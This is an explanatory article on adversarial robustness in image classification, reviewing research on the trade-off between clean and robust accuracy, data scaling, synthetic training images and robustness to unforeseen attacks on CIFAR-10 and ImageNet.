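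Tsipras and colleagues had tried a cruder compromise, leaving half the images in each training batch unaltered. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, this raised clean accuracy from 79.6% to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

On a larger network, TRADES with β = 1 had a clean accuracy of 88.6% and a robust accuracy of 49.1%. Mądry and colleagues' model scored 87.3% and 47.0% under the same attack, so TRADES was slightly better on both measures. With β = 6, TRADES scored 84.9% and 56.6%. It also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, a black-box contest with about 2,000 submissions. On average, attackers had to change pictures by 11.4% more to fool the winning entry than to fool the runner-up. Rice and colleagues found that part of the apparent advance over PGD training came from early stopping. TRADES remains useful because a developer can adjust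 the balance between clean and robust accuracy by changing β.

The split into natural and boundary error applies to every classifier, so it does not show that the two errors must conflict. They conflict in the example with alternating intervals because the classes touch. If the classes were more than 2ε apart, a classifier could place its boundary midway between them and have neither kind of error.

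### Measured distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured whether real datasets have such gaps. Hongyang Zhang, the first author of the TRADES paper, was one of the researchers. For every picture in four datasets they found the nearest training picture with a different label, using the ℓ∞ distance. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and all values are on a scale from 0 to 1:

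| Images | Budget ε | 2ε | Closest pair of training pictures | Closest test and training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The classes are more than 2ε apart in all four datasets. In CIFAR-10, even the two most similar training pictures from different classes differ by 54 of 255 steps in at least one pixel value. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can close only 16 of those steps by moving both pictures towards each other. The MNIST classes would also be more than 2ε apart at the larger budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used. Yang and colleagues got these figures after leaving out a few pictures, mainly duplicates with conflicting labels. They removed three pictures from SVHN, and three pairs of duplicates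 and two very noisy pictures from Restricted ImageNet.

If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust by measuring the distance from a picture to the nearest member of each class and choosing the closest class. An unaltered picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from every other class. If an attacker changes it by less than r, it is still less than r from the cat class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still answers "cat".

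Yang and colleagues use this result to answer Tsipras and colleagues. In the artificial problem, the weak features follow bell curves that extend indefinitely, so the two classes overlap. Yang and colleagues argue that real classes are separated by gaps several times wider than the budget. They conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification and comes from current training methods.

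They also trained a network to show that such a classifier needs no unusual architecture. On CIFAR-10 it reached 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under PGD, but its training data included the test pictures. The same type of network, trained with the same loss on the training pictures alone, scored 83.9% and 41.8%. The experiment proves that a network of this size can represent an accurate and robust rule for these 60,000 pictures, but not that anyone could find a rule that works on new ones.

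### What the distances cannot settle

The distances come from a sample of images, but the argument of Tsipras and colleagues is about the whole distribution. A sample can have wide gaps between classes even when the distribution has none. Suppose someone drew 50,000 inputs from the artificial problem with 900 weak features. The closest two inputs from different classes would typically be more than 3 apart in ℓ∞ distance, far more than the 0.4 required for separation at a budget of 0.2, because at least one of the 900 independent features almost always differs by that much. The sample would pass the test of Yang and colleagues by a wider margin than CIFAR-10 does, although no classifier can be both accurate and robust on the distribution.

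Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. They reply that very similar pictures from different classes, if they exist, are too rare to appear in the test sets. But the artificial problem also produces samples without close pairs, so the absence of such pairs is weak evidence of how a classifier would do on new pictures.

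Human vision is better evidence that an accurate and robust classifier exists, because people recognise the objects in these pictures even after changes of 8/255. Prach and Lampert rely on this argument, which, unlike the measured distances, also applies to new pictures. But it shows only that a robust classifier can be as accurate as a person. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle details that people ignore. The last few points of a standard model's accuracy could depend on such details, even if most of the present gap does not.

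Even when a perfect robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn from the available data. Prach and Lampert prove this with a family of artificial problems. In the problem for a training set of 50,000 examples, each input consists of 23 numbers. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a class to each of their 2²² (about 4.2 million) combinations. The last number encodes the class as +δ or −δ, where δ is tiny.

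A standard model can read the class from the sign of the last number and is always right. A robust model cannot use that number, because an attacker can set it to zero, so it has to learn the rule for the other 22. The training set covers at most 1.2% of their combinations, and because the rule is arbitrary, the model can only guess on the rest. On average over the possible rules, no learning algorithm can exceed a robust accuracy of 50.6%. A model that ignores the last number would also have to guess on most unaltered inputs, so its clean accuracy would fall from 100% to about 50%.

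The classes in this problem are well separated, since any two inputs from different classes differ by 2 in at least one of the 22 large numbers. Someone who knew the rule could write a perfect robust classifier. The loss of clean accuracy comes entirely from having too few examples.

Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same structure in CIFAR-10 photographs. The 16 patterns along which the pictures vary most account for about 72% of the variation. A standard network trained on these patterns alone classified at least 99% of the training pictures correctly but only about 43% of the test pictures. They then combined these 16 patterns with the faint ones from number 513 onwards, leaving out those in between. Standard training reached 86% clean accuracy on this version, while a provably robust network reached 35% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.14. The full dataset is a less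 extreme case because it includes the omitted patterns, which help robust models.

The size of the network could also be an obstacle. In response to Yang and colleagues, *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that when classes are separated, a network of moderate size can classify every training example robustly. It also proves that classifying new examples robustly may require a number of weights that grows exponentially with the number of input values, even if a flat boundary separates the classes. If the pictures really vary in only a few ways, the number of weights grows exponentially with the number of those ways instead.

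These worst-case results can be misleading. Li and colleagues note that, without the flat boundary, the same kind of analysis implies that even ordinary accuracy can require exponentially large networks, contrary to experience with real data. In *Adversarial Fine-tune with Dynamically Regulated Adversary* (2022), Hou, Zhou and colleagues also suspect that common networks are too small, because adversarial training barely lowers clean accuracy on MNIST but lowers it by about ten points on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert found that their robust networks could already fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly under attack, so size did not limit those networks with the data available.

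Wider gaps between classes can make learning much easier in simple cases. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers classes that a flat boundary can separate with a margin γ beyond the perturbation budget. A suitable algorithm has a robust error of at most order Δ²/(γ²n), where n is the number of examples and Δ is the largest distance between any two inputs. Doubling γ reduces this bound to a quarter. The result does not transfer directly to photographs, because no flat boundary separates cats from dogs in pixel values.

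Recent papers often treat the trade-off between accuracy and robustness as settled. Teymourian and colleagues call it "known", citing the TRADES paper and work by Tsipras and colleagues, but the proofs in both concern artificial data. Wang and colleagues are more careful, writing that the two goals can conflict "under certain data distributions".

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) limits how much conflict between robustness and accuracy the data alone can force. It covers two-class problems and allows classifiers of any complexity. For a perturbation budget ε, it proves that the distance between the boundaries of the best robust classifier and the most accurate possible classifier is at most of order √ε, or of order ε if the most accurate boundary is regular enough. This distance therefore shrinks to zero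 as the budget does. The result is consistent with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which applies only when the budget is at least twice the weak features' distance from zero. But it cannot show how many of the 7.6 points lost on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are unavoidable, because it does not bound the error rate or give a figure for a particular budget.

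## What else causes the accuracy loss, and how far it can be reduced

Even if part of the trade-off is inherent in the images, developers can recover some of the lost accuracy with more training data or a better training objective. The CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues released in 2017 has a clean accuracy of 87.1% and a robust accuracy of 44.0%. By 2025 the best figures had reached 95.8% and 75.0%. Researchers have attributed the original loss to too few training examples and to training objectives stricter than robustness requires. Each explanation has led to testable remedies.

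### Too few examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. In their artificial problem, each input is a list of d numbers, scattered around a fixed centre for one class and around its mirror image for the other. At suitable noise levels, a single labelled example is enough for high clean accuracy. But for a given ℓ∞ budget, the number of examples that any learning algorithm needs for robustness grows in proportion to √d / log d. By that measure, moving from 32 by 32 colour images to 224 by 224, a common size for ImageNet, multiplies the requirement by almost five.

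A calculation for inputs with 3,072 values shows why. Suppose each value of the centre is +1 or −1, in a pattern that the classifier has to learn, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The simplest method reverses the signs of the labelled examples from class −1, averages all the examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. With one example, this classifier gets about 98.5% of ordinary inputs right, because the noise in its weights mostly cancels out. An ℓ∞ attacker can make the noise add up instead, shifting the classifier's output by up to the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The noise makes the weights about four times as large on average, so an attack with a budget of 0.5 reduces accuracy to about 1%. Accuracy under the same attack is about 93% with ten examples and about 99.9% with 25.

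Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) found in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that a shortage of data can also cause robust training to reduce clean accuracy. They proved that adding altered examples with correct labels can increase the error on ordinary inputs, even if the learner could represent a perfect robust model.

Even a small regression problem can show this effect. Suppose a model predicts a number from three inputs, and the correct output always equals the third. The only training example is (1, 0, 1), with output 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and a common rule is to choose the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is (½, 0, ½). An attacker can change the example to (0, 1, 1), for which the correct output is still 1. Under the same rule, the weights that fit both examples are (⅓, ⅓, ⅔). These are closer to the true weights,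 (0, 0, 1), but they put weight on the second input. If the inputs vary independently around zero, with a variance of 16 for the second and 1 for the others, the average squared error on unattacked examples rises from 0.5 to 2.

Unlabelled data can fix this because it shows which inputs vary most. In robust self-training, the developer trains a standard model, uses it to label the unlabelled data, and then trains a robust model on all the data. In the regression problem, the robust model has to fit both versions of the labelled example and otherwise stay as close as possible to the standard model's predictions. Its weights are about (0.06, 0.06, 0.94), and its error is 0.06, compared with 0.5 for the standard model. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in linear regression without noise, given enough unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher error on ordinary inputs than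 standard training.

The method also works on photographs, although the proof does not cover them. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used robust self-training on CIFAR-10 with extra pictures. RobustBench lists its model at 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy, while a larger network trained with TRADES on the original pictures scores 84.92% and 53.08%. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Alignment* that on the order of √d unlabelled examples can close the gap between ordinary and robust learning for the artificial problem of Schmidt and colleagues.

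### Demands that are too strict

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off* that adversarial training often pushes the decision boundary much further from the training pictures in some directions than the budget requires. The extra margin gives no protection within the budget, and it can put ordinary pictures from a neighbouring class on the wrong side of the boundary.

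Their remedy adds a "helper" example for each training picture x. The attack finds a harmful change r within the budget, and the model learns to keep the correct label at x + r, as usual. The developer then doubles the change and trains the model to give x + 2r the label that a standard model gives to x + r. That label is usually wrong for x, so the model's decision boundary has to fall between x + r and x + 2r.

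RobustBench includes pairs of models with the same architecture, one trained with helpers and one without, that both use a million synthetic images. On a small network, the model trained with helpers has 86.86% clean accuracy and 57.09% robust accuracy, compared with 83.53% and 56.66% for a 2021 model trained without them. On a larger network, the gains are only 0.8 and 0.2 points. The training methods also differ in other ways, so helpers may not account for the whole improvement.

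Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, criticise the usual training objective. Let p(x) be the true class probabilities for a picture x, and f(x) the probabilities that the model gives. The usual objective penalises the largest difference between p(x) and f(x′) over all allowed versions x′ of the picture. Suppose a picture is a cat with probability 0.9, but an allowed change makes it more ambiguous and lowers the true probability to 0.6. The target at x′ is still 0.9, so a model that gives the true probability everywhere is not the best one under this objective.

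Pang and colleagues compare f(x′) with p(x′) instead, so the most accurate possible model is also the most robust one by definition. Nobody knows p(x′) for an altered photograph, so they bound the difference using quantities a developer can estimate. In practice, the main change is that they measure the difference between two sets of probabilities by their squared distance. On RobustBench, which still uses the usual definition of robustness, their medium-sized network gains 1.3 points of clean accuracy and 0.3 points of robust accuracy over the 2021 models that use a million synthetic pictures. Their largest network gains 0.5 points of clean accuracy but loses 0.9 points of robust accuracy.

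In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues suggest that the training budget is too large for some pictures. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified the correctly classified training pictures that an attack could flip with a change of only 0.8/255. Reducing the training changes for these pictures from 8/255 to 0.8/255 improved clean accuracy and barely affected robust accuracy. Doing the same for all the other pictures greatly reduced robustness. Their method therefore uses a smaller fixed budget for pictures near the decision boundary. It also trains the model so that its answer on a blend of two altered pictures matches the blend of its answers on the unaltered versions.

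Changing how often a model trains on unaltered pictures gives a less favourable trade-off. Hou and Liu tried this with their version of WideResNet-28-10, which takes the expected attack strength as an input. Giving more weight to unaltered pictures raised clean accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56% but lowered accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 48.27% to 46.63%.

### Synthetic training images

The largest improvements on CIFAR-10 have come from additional training pictures, most of them synthetic. A developer trains a generative model on the 50,000 original pictures, has it produce millions more in the same ten classes, and uses both kinds in adversarial training. These RobustBench results all come from WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million weights:

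| Pictures added to the original training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Extra real pictures (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million synthetic (2021) | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic, newer generator (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* reported the 2023 result. Its model used half as many synthetic pictures as the best 2021 model, but a better diffusion model generated them, and clean and robust accuracy both rose by about 4.5 points. The two accuracies improved together at almost every step, so the earlier models had not reached a limit set by the images.

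*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested different mixes of original and synthetic training pictures on the same network. The network was a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and lets every patch influence how it processes the others. Trained on only the original pictures, it had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. When 10% of the training pictures were synthetic, these rose to 88.9% and 62.6%. Robust accuracy was highest with 90% synthetic pictures, at 73.8%, with clean accuracy at 94.4%. Training on synthetic pictures alone did nearly as well.

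The generator learns from the same 50,000 photographs, so it adds no new observations, but training on its pictures still makes the classifier more robust on new photographs. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call this arguably the most effective remedy so far for robust overfitting. They suspect that realism is not the main reason it works, since synthetic pictures are also easier to classify than real ones.

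With abundant data, the developer also gives up less robustness for a given gain in clean accuracy. In the TRADES experiments on a ResNet-18, lowering the weight β from 5 to 1 raised clean accuracy by 5.3 points and lowered robust accuracy by 6.0 points. Wu and colleagues trained with 50 million synthetic pictures. Lowering β from 5 to 2 raised their model's clean accuracy from 93.39% to 95.21% and its robust accuracy slightly, from 70.98% to 71.22%. The two experiments also used different networks, so data may not explain the whole difference.

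### A scaling law for robustness

To find out how far larger networks and more data can help, Bartoldson and colleagues carried out 238 training runs on CIFAR-10, using more than 10²² arithmetic operations in total. To fit their scaling laws, they trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures. They varied the quality of the pictures with seven generator settings and measured it by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. A lower FID is better, and theirs ranged from 35.54 to 1.65.

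They fitted several formulas to the results. The one behind their main forecast is

L = 6.69 / N⁰·²⁴ + B / D⁰·²³ + E,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. L is the TRADES loss on test pictures under a 40-step PGD attack, so it reflects performance on both ordinary and altered pictures. B and E depend on picture quality. For a perfect generator, with an FID of 0, B is 9.89 and E is 0.48. For the best generator they had, the formula gives about 7.5 and 0.56. A straight line fitted to their results converts the loss into robust accuracy:

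robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L.

For the largest network in these runs, trained on 100 million pictures from the best generator, the predicted loss is 0.73, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 71%. The size of the network contributes 0.06 of that loss, the number of pictures 0.11, and E the remaining 0.56. Making both the network and the dataset ten times larger would require about a hundred times as much computation and raise the predicted accuracy only to about 76%.

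Scaling cannot remove E, so robust accuracy levels off at about 84% with the best generator and about 90% with a perfect one. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with unlimited perfect data, approaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That is roughly 700 million times the number of operations their most robust model took, which was about 1.4 × 10²¹. At 10³⁰ operations, the formula gives a robust accuracy of about 89%, with a network of some three trillion weights.

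Within the range of the experiments, the scaling laws predicted the loss well, including on two sets of synthetic pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. The laws also indicated that the 2023 model was too large for the amount of data its developers used. With the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size on more pictures and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. Clean accuracy was almost unchanged, at 93.11%. With more computation, a network of 366 million weights reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

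The 90% plateau is much less certain, because it extends a trend across almost nine orders of magnitude of computation and assumes a perfect generator, which nobody has tested. It also assumes that the linear relationship between loss and accuracy holds far beyond the data. Another formula from the same paper fits the experiments about as well but puts E at 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the plateau to about 87% under the same conversion. All the networks were WideResNets trained in nearly the same way, so a new architecture or training method could have a different limit. Although the forecast can't reliably establish an exact ceiling, it is good evidence that enlarging these networks is an impractical way to solve the problem.

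Larger datasets also brought diminishing returns in a very different test. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks used visible changes, such as geometric masks and altered styles, with no norm budget and no access to the model. Ten times as much data lowered the attacks' success rate by an average of 3.2 points. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets outperformed models trained on far larger ones.

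### Altered images that no longer match their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues then looked for a cause of the plateau in the test images. Their best model failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified the altered versions of these images without a time limit, and then the originals. On average, they recognised about 64% of the altered images. If people also classified the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

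Some of the altered pictures clearly showed the wrong object. In one, a horse now looked like a dog, and a model that answered "dog" would be marked wrong. To estimate how many pictures the attack had spoiled, Bartoldson and colleagues combined people's answers with those of GPT-4, an AI model that can interpret images. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. This rule made 727 pictures invalid. In 39% of them, most of the people and the model agreed on the same wrong class. The others showed no clear object.

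According to the paper's summary, about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels, but 727 images are 7.3% of the test set. The higher figure comes from the human error rate, which includes mistakes people make without any attack. The raters were about 25% less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals, which implies that they also got 11% to 15% of the originals wrong. A third or more of the errors behind the 10% figure might therefore have happened without the attack.

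Three raters from one research group are too few for a precise estimate of human performance. The 90.46% figure also assumes that people make no mistakes on the 7,371 pictures they never saw. The attack was designed to fool the network, so one designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further. The human figure is close to the predicted plateau, which is suggestive, but neither number is precise enough to confirm the other.

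By a rough count, label errors explain only part of the problem. After Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid pictures, their model's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people. The model still failed on 1,902 pictures whose labels they considered valid. The invalid pictures do weaken the argument that human vision shows perfect robustness is possible at 8/255. Changes of that size usually don't mislead people when they come from an attack on a standard model, but attacks on very robust models alter the visible content more.

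Altered pictures can also mislead a model during training. In an example from Bartoldson and colleagues, the ten-step attack used in training made a horse look partly like a dog, but the picture was still labeled a horse. Removing such pictures might improve both accuracies, but the researchers did not test this.

### Changing or blending trained models

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so some developers try to improve a model after training. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operation that replaces a value inside the network with the average for its channel when the two are close. This removes small variations that an attacker might exploit.

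MeanSparse lost its apparent gain over the best model by Bartoldson and colleagues once an adaptive attack used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation to get around the blocked gradient. The gain also disappeared for another CIFAR-10 model, which scored 71.07% without MeanSparse and 68.94% with it. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists the original model at 42.66% and the MeanSparse version at 42.25%. In all three cases, the best available test gives no evidence that MeanSparse helps.

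*MixedNUTS* (2024) combines the outputs of a standard network and a robust one. It relies on the fact that robust models tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Suppose the blend weights the robust network's probabilities by 0.7 and the standard network's by 0.3. On an ordinary picture of a cat, the robust network wrongly gives "dog" 60% and "cat" 40%, while the standard network gives "cat" 100%. The blend gives "cat" 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.58, which corrects the mistake. If an attack makes the standard network give "dog" 100% but the robust network still gives "cat" 75%, the blend gives "cat" 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525, so the attack fails.

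With these weights, the combined prediction is correct even when the other network is completely fooled, as long as the robust network's lead for the correct class is more than 0.3/0.7, or 43 percentage points. *MixedNUTS* first transforms the robust network's scores to widen the difference between its high-confidence and low-confidence answers, so that its answer prevails when it is likely to be right. Neither network needs further training.

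On CIFAR-10, *MixedNUTS* has a clean accuracy of 95.19% and a robust accuracy of 69.71% under an adaptive attack. RobustBench lists two robust networks of the kind *MixedNUTS* uses, with clean accuracies of about 93.3% and robust accuracies of 70.69% and 71.07%. Compared with these networks, the blend gains about 1.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.0 to 1.4 points of robust accuracy. It has to run two large networks on every picture, and some of the gain comes from extra real training data. For a system that receives mostly ordinary pictures, this is still a better trade-off than most changes to the training objective offer.

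### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Wu and colleagues reached the best combination of clean and robust accuracy so far by replacing the WideResNet with a vision transformer. Earlier transformers had done worse on CIFAR-10, apparently because they overfitted its small training set. With 50 million synthetic images, a transformer with 85 million weights scored 94.35% clean and 71.31% robust, slightly better than WideResNets three times its size. Training it three times as long raised the scores to 94.92% and 72.52%. A transformer with 302 million weights, trained for longer still, reached 95.76% and 74.97%.

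They had also changed the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, so they tested the new one on a WideResNet. It improved robust accuracy there by only 0.1 points, which suggests that the architecture was responsible for most of the gain. Their best model also beat the one by Bartoldson and colleagues, even though it had fewer weights and was trained on fewer distinct synthetic pictures of lower quality. A scaling law fitted only to WideResNets could not have predicted this result, but the result is still well below the 90% plateau.

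Huang and colleagues use the diffusion model's internal representations as well as the pictures it generates. A diffusion model has to represent an image's main content to remove noise from it, and these representations are varied and somewhat resistant to small changes. During adversarial training, they add a small network that predicts the diffusion model's representation from the classifier's internal values on an altered picture, and they reward the classifier when the prediction is accurate. They discard the diffusion model and the extra network after training, so the classifier takes no longer to run.

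Without synthetic pictures, this raised a WideResNet's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.62% to 89.18% and its robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. For a transformer trained with 50 million synthetic pictures, it raised clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%. The smaller gain suggests that the representations and the synthetic pictures supply some of the same information. Huang and colleagues also tried representations from a network trained to classify noisy pictures instead of generating clean ones. Robust accuracy was then lower than with no added representations, so exposure to noise alone does not explain the benefit.

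These are the strongest CIFAR-10 results from 2024 onwards, using the adaptive attack for MeanSparse and MixedNUTS and AutoAttack for the others:

| Model | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, 300 million synthetic pictures | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| MixedNUTS blend | 2024 | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Large vision transformer | 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
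| Smaller transformer with diffusion representations | 2026 | 95.13% | 72.03% |

The large transformer is more accurate on ordinary pictures than RobustBench's standard WideResNet, which scores 94.78%. That network is older and was trained only on the original pictures, so the comparison doesn't show that networks can now be made robust without losing accuracy. The best standard CIFAR-10 model scores about 99.5% on ordinary pictures, and the transformer makes roughly eight times as many mistakes. Bunzel found that an accuracy gap remains between standard and robust networks even when they have the same architecture.

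Harder datasets leave much more room for improvement. On CIFAR-100, the large transformer by Wu and colleagues reached 82.45% clean accuracy but only 44.07% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues' method raised a transformer's clean accuracy from 74.67% to 76.86% and its robust accuracy at 4/255 from 54.88% to 55.53%.

### Whether robust models categorise images as people do

People classify pictures accurately, and most small changes don't fool them, so a model that categorized pictures as people do might lose little accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a study from November 2026, tested whether adversarial training produces such models. The researchers took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to search for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. For example, one might classify a picture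 as a lion and the other as a race car. They made 1,008 such pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes, with ten people judging each picture.

On pictures designed to make it disagree with another model, each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The pictures were not simply too confusing, because each person's choice matched the majority of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better on pictures where all ten people gave the same answer.

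The search was designed to find each model's worst disagreements, so these figures are weak evidence about typical pictures. The researchers therefore also tested 17 robust models from RobustBench that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The models with higher robust accuracy were not measurably closer to human judgement.

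This is consistent with the models' robustness scores, because the generated pictures were not small alterations of ordinary photographs. Adversarial training controls a model's answers only within the perturbation budget around its training pictures, and provides no direct training signal for where categories should end beyond it. The researchers suggest training classifiers to model what the pictures in each class look like, since such classifiers matched human judgements better in earlier tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Nobody has yet shown that this works on ImageNet.

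## Attacks the model was not trained on

Before adversarial training begins, the developer chooses which kinds of image changes the model will train on, but attackers can use others. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) argued that real attackers are unlikely to limit themselves to changes that are small under a norm, or to keep using the same attack. They tested ImageNet models with attacks the models had not been trained on, including four new ones, and found that the defences of the time gave little protection.

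### What each budget allows

Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by the full ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, or 0.031, makes an ℓ2 change of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 limit but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so a model could resist every change in one set and still fail on changes in the other.

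Some researchers also use the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. A common ℓ1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12, which lets the attacker move twelve values across their whole range, or all 3,072 values by about one step out of 255 each.

Which attacker is stronger depends on the model. In a linear classifier with equal weights on all 3,072 input values, the ℓ∞ attacker can shift the score about 3.5 times as far as the ℓ2 attacker, but if a single value has all the weight, the ℓ2 attacker can shift it sixteen times as far. Training a linear model against ℓ∞ attacks favours a small sum of absolute weights. The model may then rely on a few values, which leaves it exposed to large changes in them.

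ℓ1 attacks do not always need large changes to single values. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested attacks with the same ℓ1 budget but a cap of 32/255 or less on the change to any single value. Against standard models, the capped attacks kept a median of 97% of the uncapped attacks' success. The cap's effect varied much more among adversarially trained models.

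Patches far exceed all three budgets. A sticker covering 5 by 5 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture changes 75 values. If each value moves by half its range, the change has an ℓ2 size of 4.3 and an ℓ1 size of 37.5. A model that resists changes within the usual budgets may therefore still be fooled by a patch.

### Scores against unfamiliar attacks

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 against either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks, then tested both versions with twelve kinds of attack. These are some of the accuracies:

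| Attack | Trained on ℓ2 | Trained on ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 85.5% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 70.0% | 59.4% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 29.4% | 51.0% |
| Colour changes | 33.7% | 56.3% |
| Artificial snow | 24.6% | 36.8% |
| Small shifts in pixel positions | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| Worst of all twelve | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The ℓ2 model did much worse under the ℓ∞ attack than the ℓ∞ model did under the ℓ2 attack, as the geometry would suggest. Both models nearly always failed when the attacker moved pixels slightly instead of changing their values. Some unfamiliar attacks did little harm, such as one called Glitch, under which the models kept 80.3% and 75.9% accuracy. Their average accuracies over all twelve attacks were 44% and 49%, but an attacker who could choose the best attack for each picture would almost always succeed.

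Protection also fades when the attacker uses the same norm with a larger budget. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained ImageNet models with a budget of 2/255. Their ResNet-50 was 60.6% accurate on clean images, but under PGD its accuracy was 31.5% at 2/255, 13.2% at 4/255 and 8.2% at 5/255.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) tests CIFAR-10 classifiers against an attacker who can rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. Under this attack, a standard model had 5.9% accuracy, and a model trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 had only about 9%. Training on rotated and shifted images raised accuracy to about 83%, but the resulting model had 0.0% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack.

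*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, and compared each model's accuracy with that of a small network trained against the exact attack being used. The best model averaged 68% of the small network's accuracy. Under its worst attack, no model reached more than 3.3% of the small network's accuracy, and all 16 did worse than random guessing. The test was severe because the leading models had trained on at most 12% of the 180 attacks. In separate experiments, extra training images improved average performance but not the worst case, and larger networks generally did worse than small ones.

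Training on visible changes has similar limits. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 models on pictures partly covered by see-through coloured masks. The training carried over to masks of new shapes, sizes and angles, but not to new colours. Six people classified masked pictures correctly more than 93% of the time, even with the heaviest masks.

### Training on several attacks at once

A developer can add more attacks to the training, and Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of doing this. Their "max" method runs every attack on each image and trains on the adversarial example with the highest loss, while their "avg" method trains on all of them. With both methods, the computation needed to make adversarial examples grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

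They also used the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues to prove that resisting one attack can make it impossible to resist another. In the version with 900 weak features, an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.2 can reverse all the weak features but cannot change the sign of the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can move the strong feature from 1 to −1 but can hardly change the sum of the weak ones.

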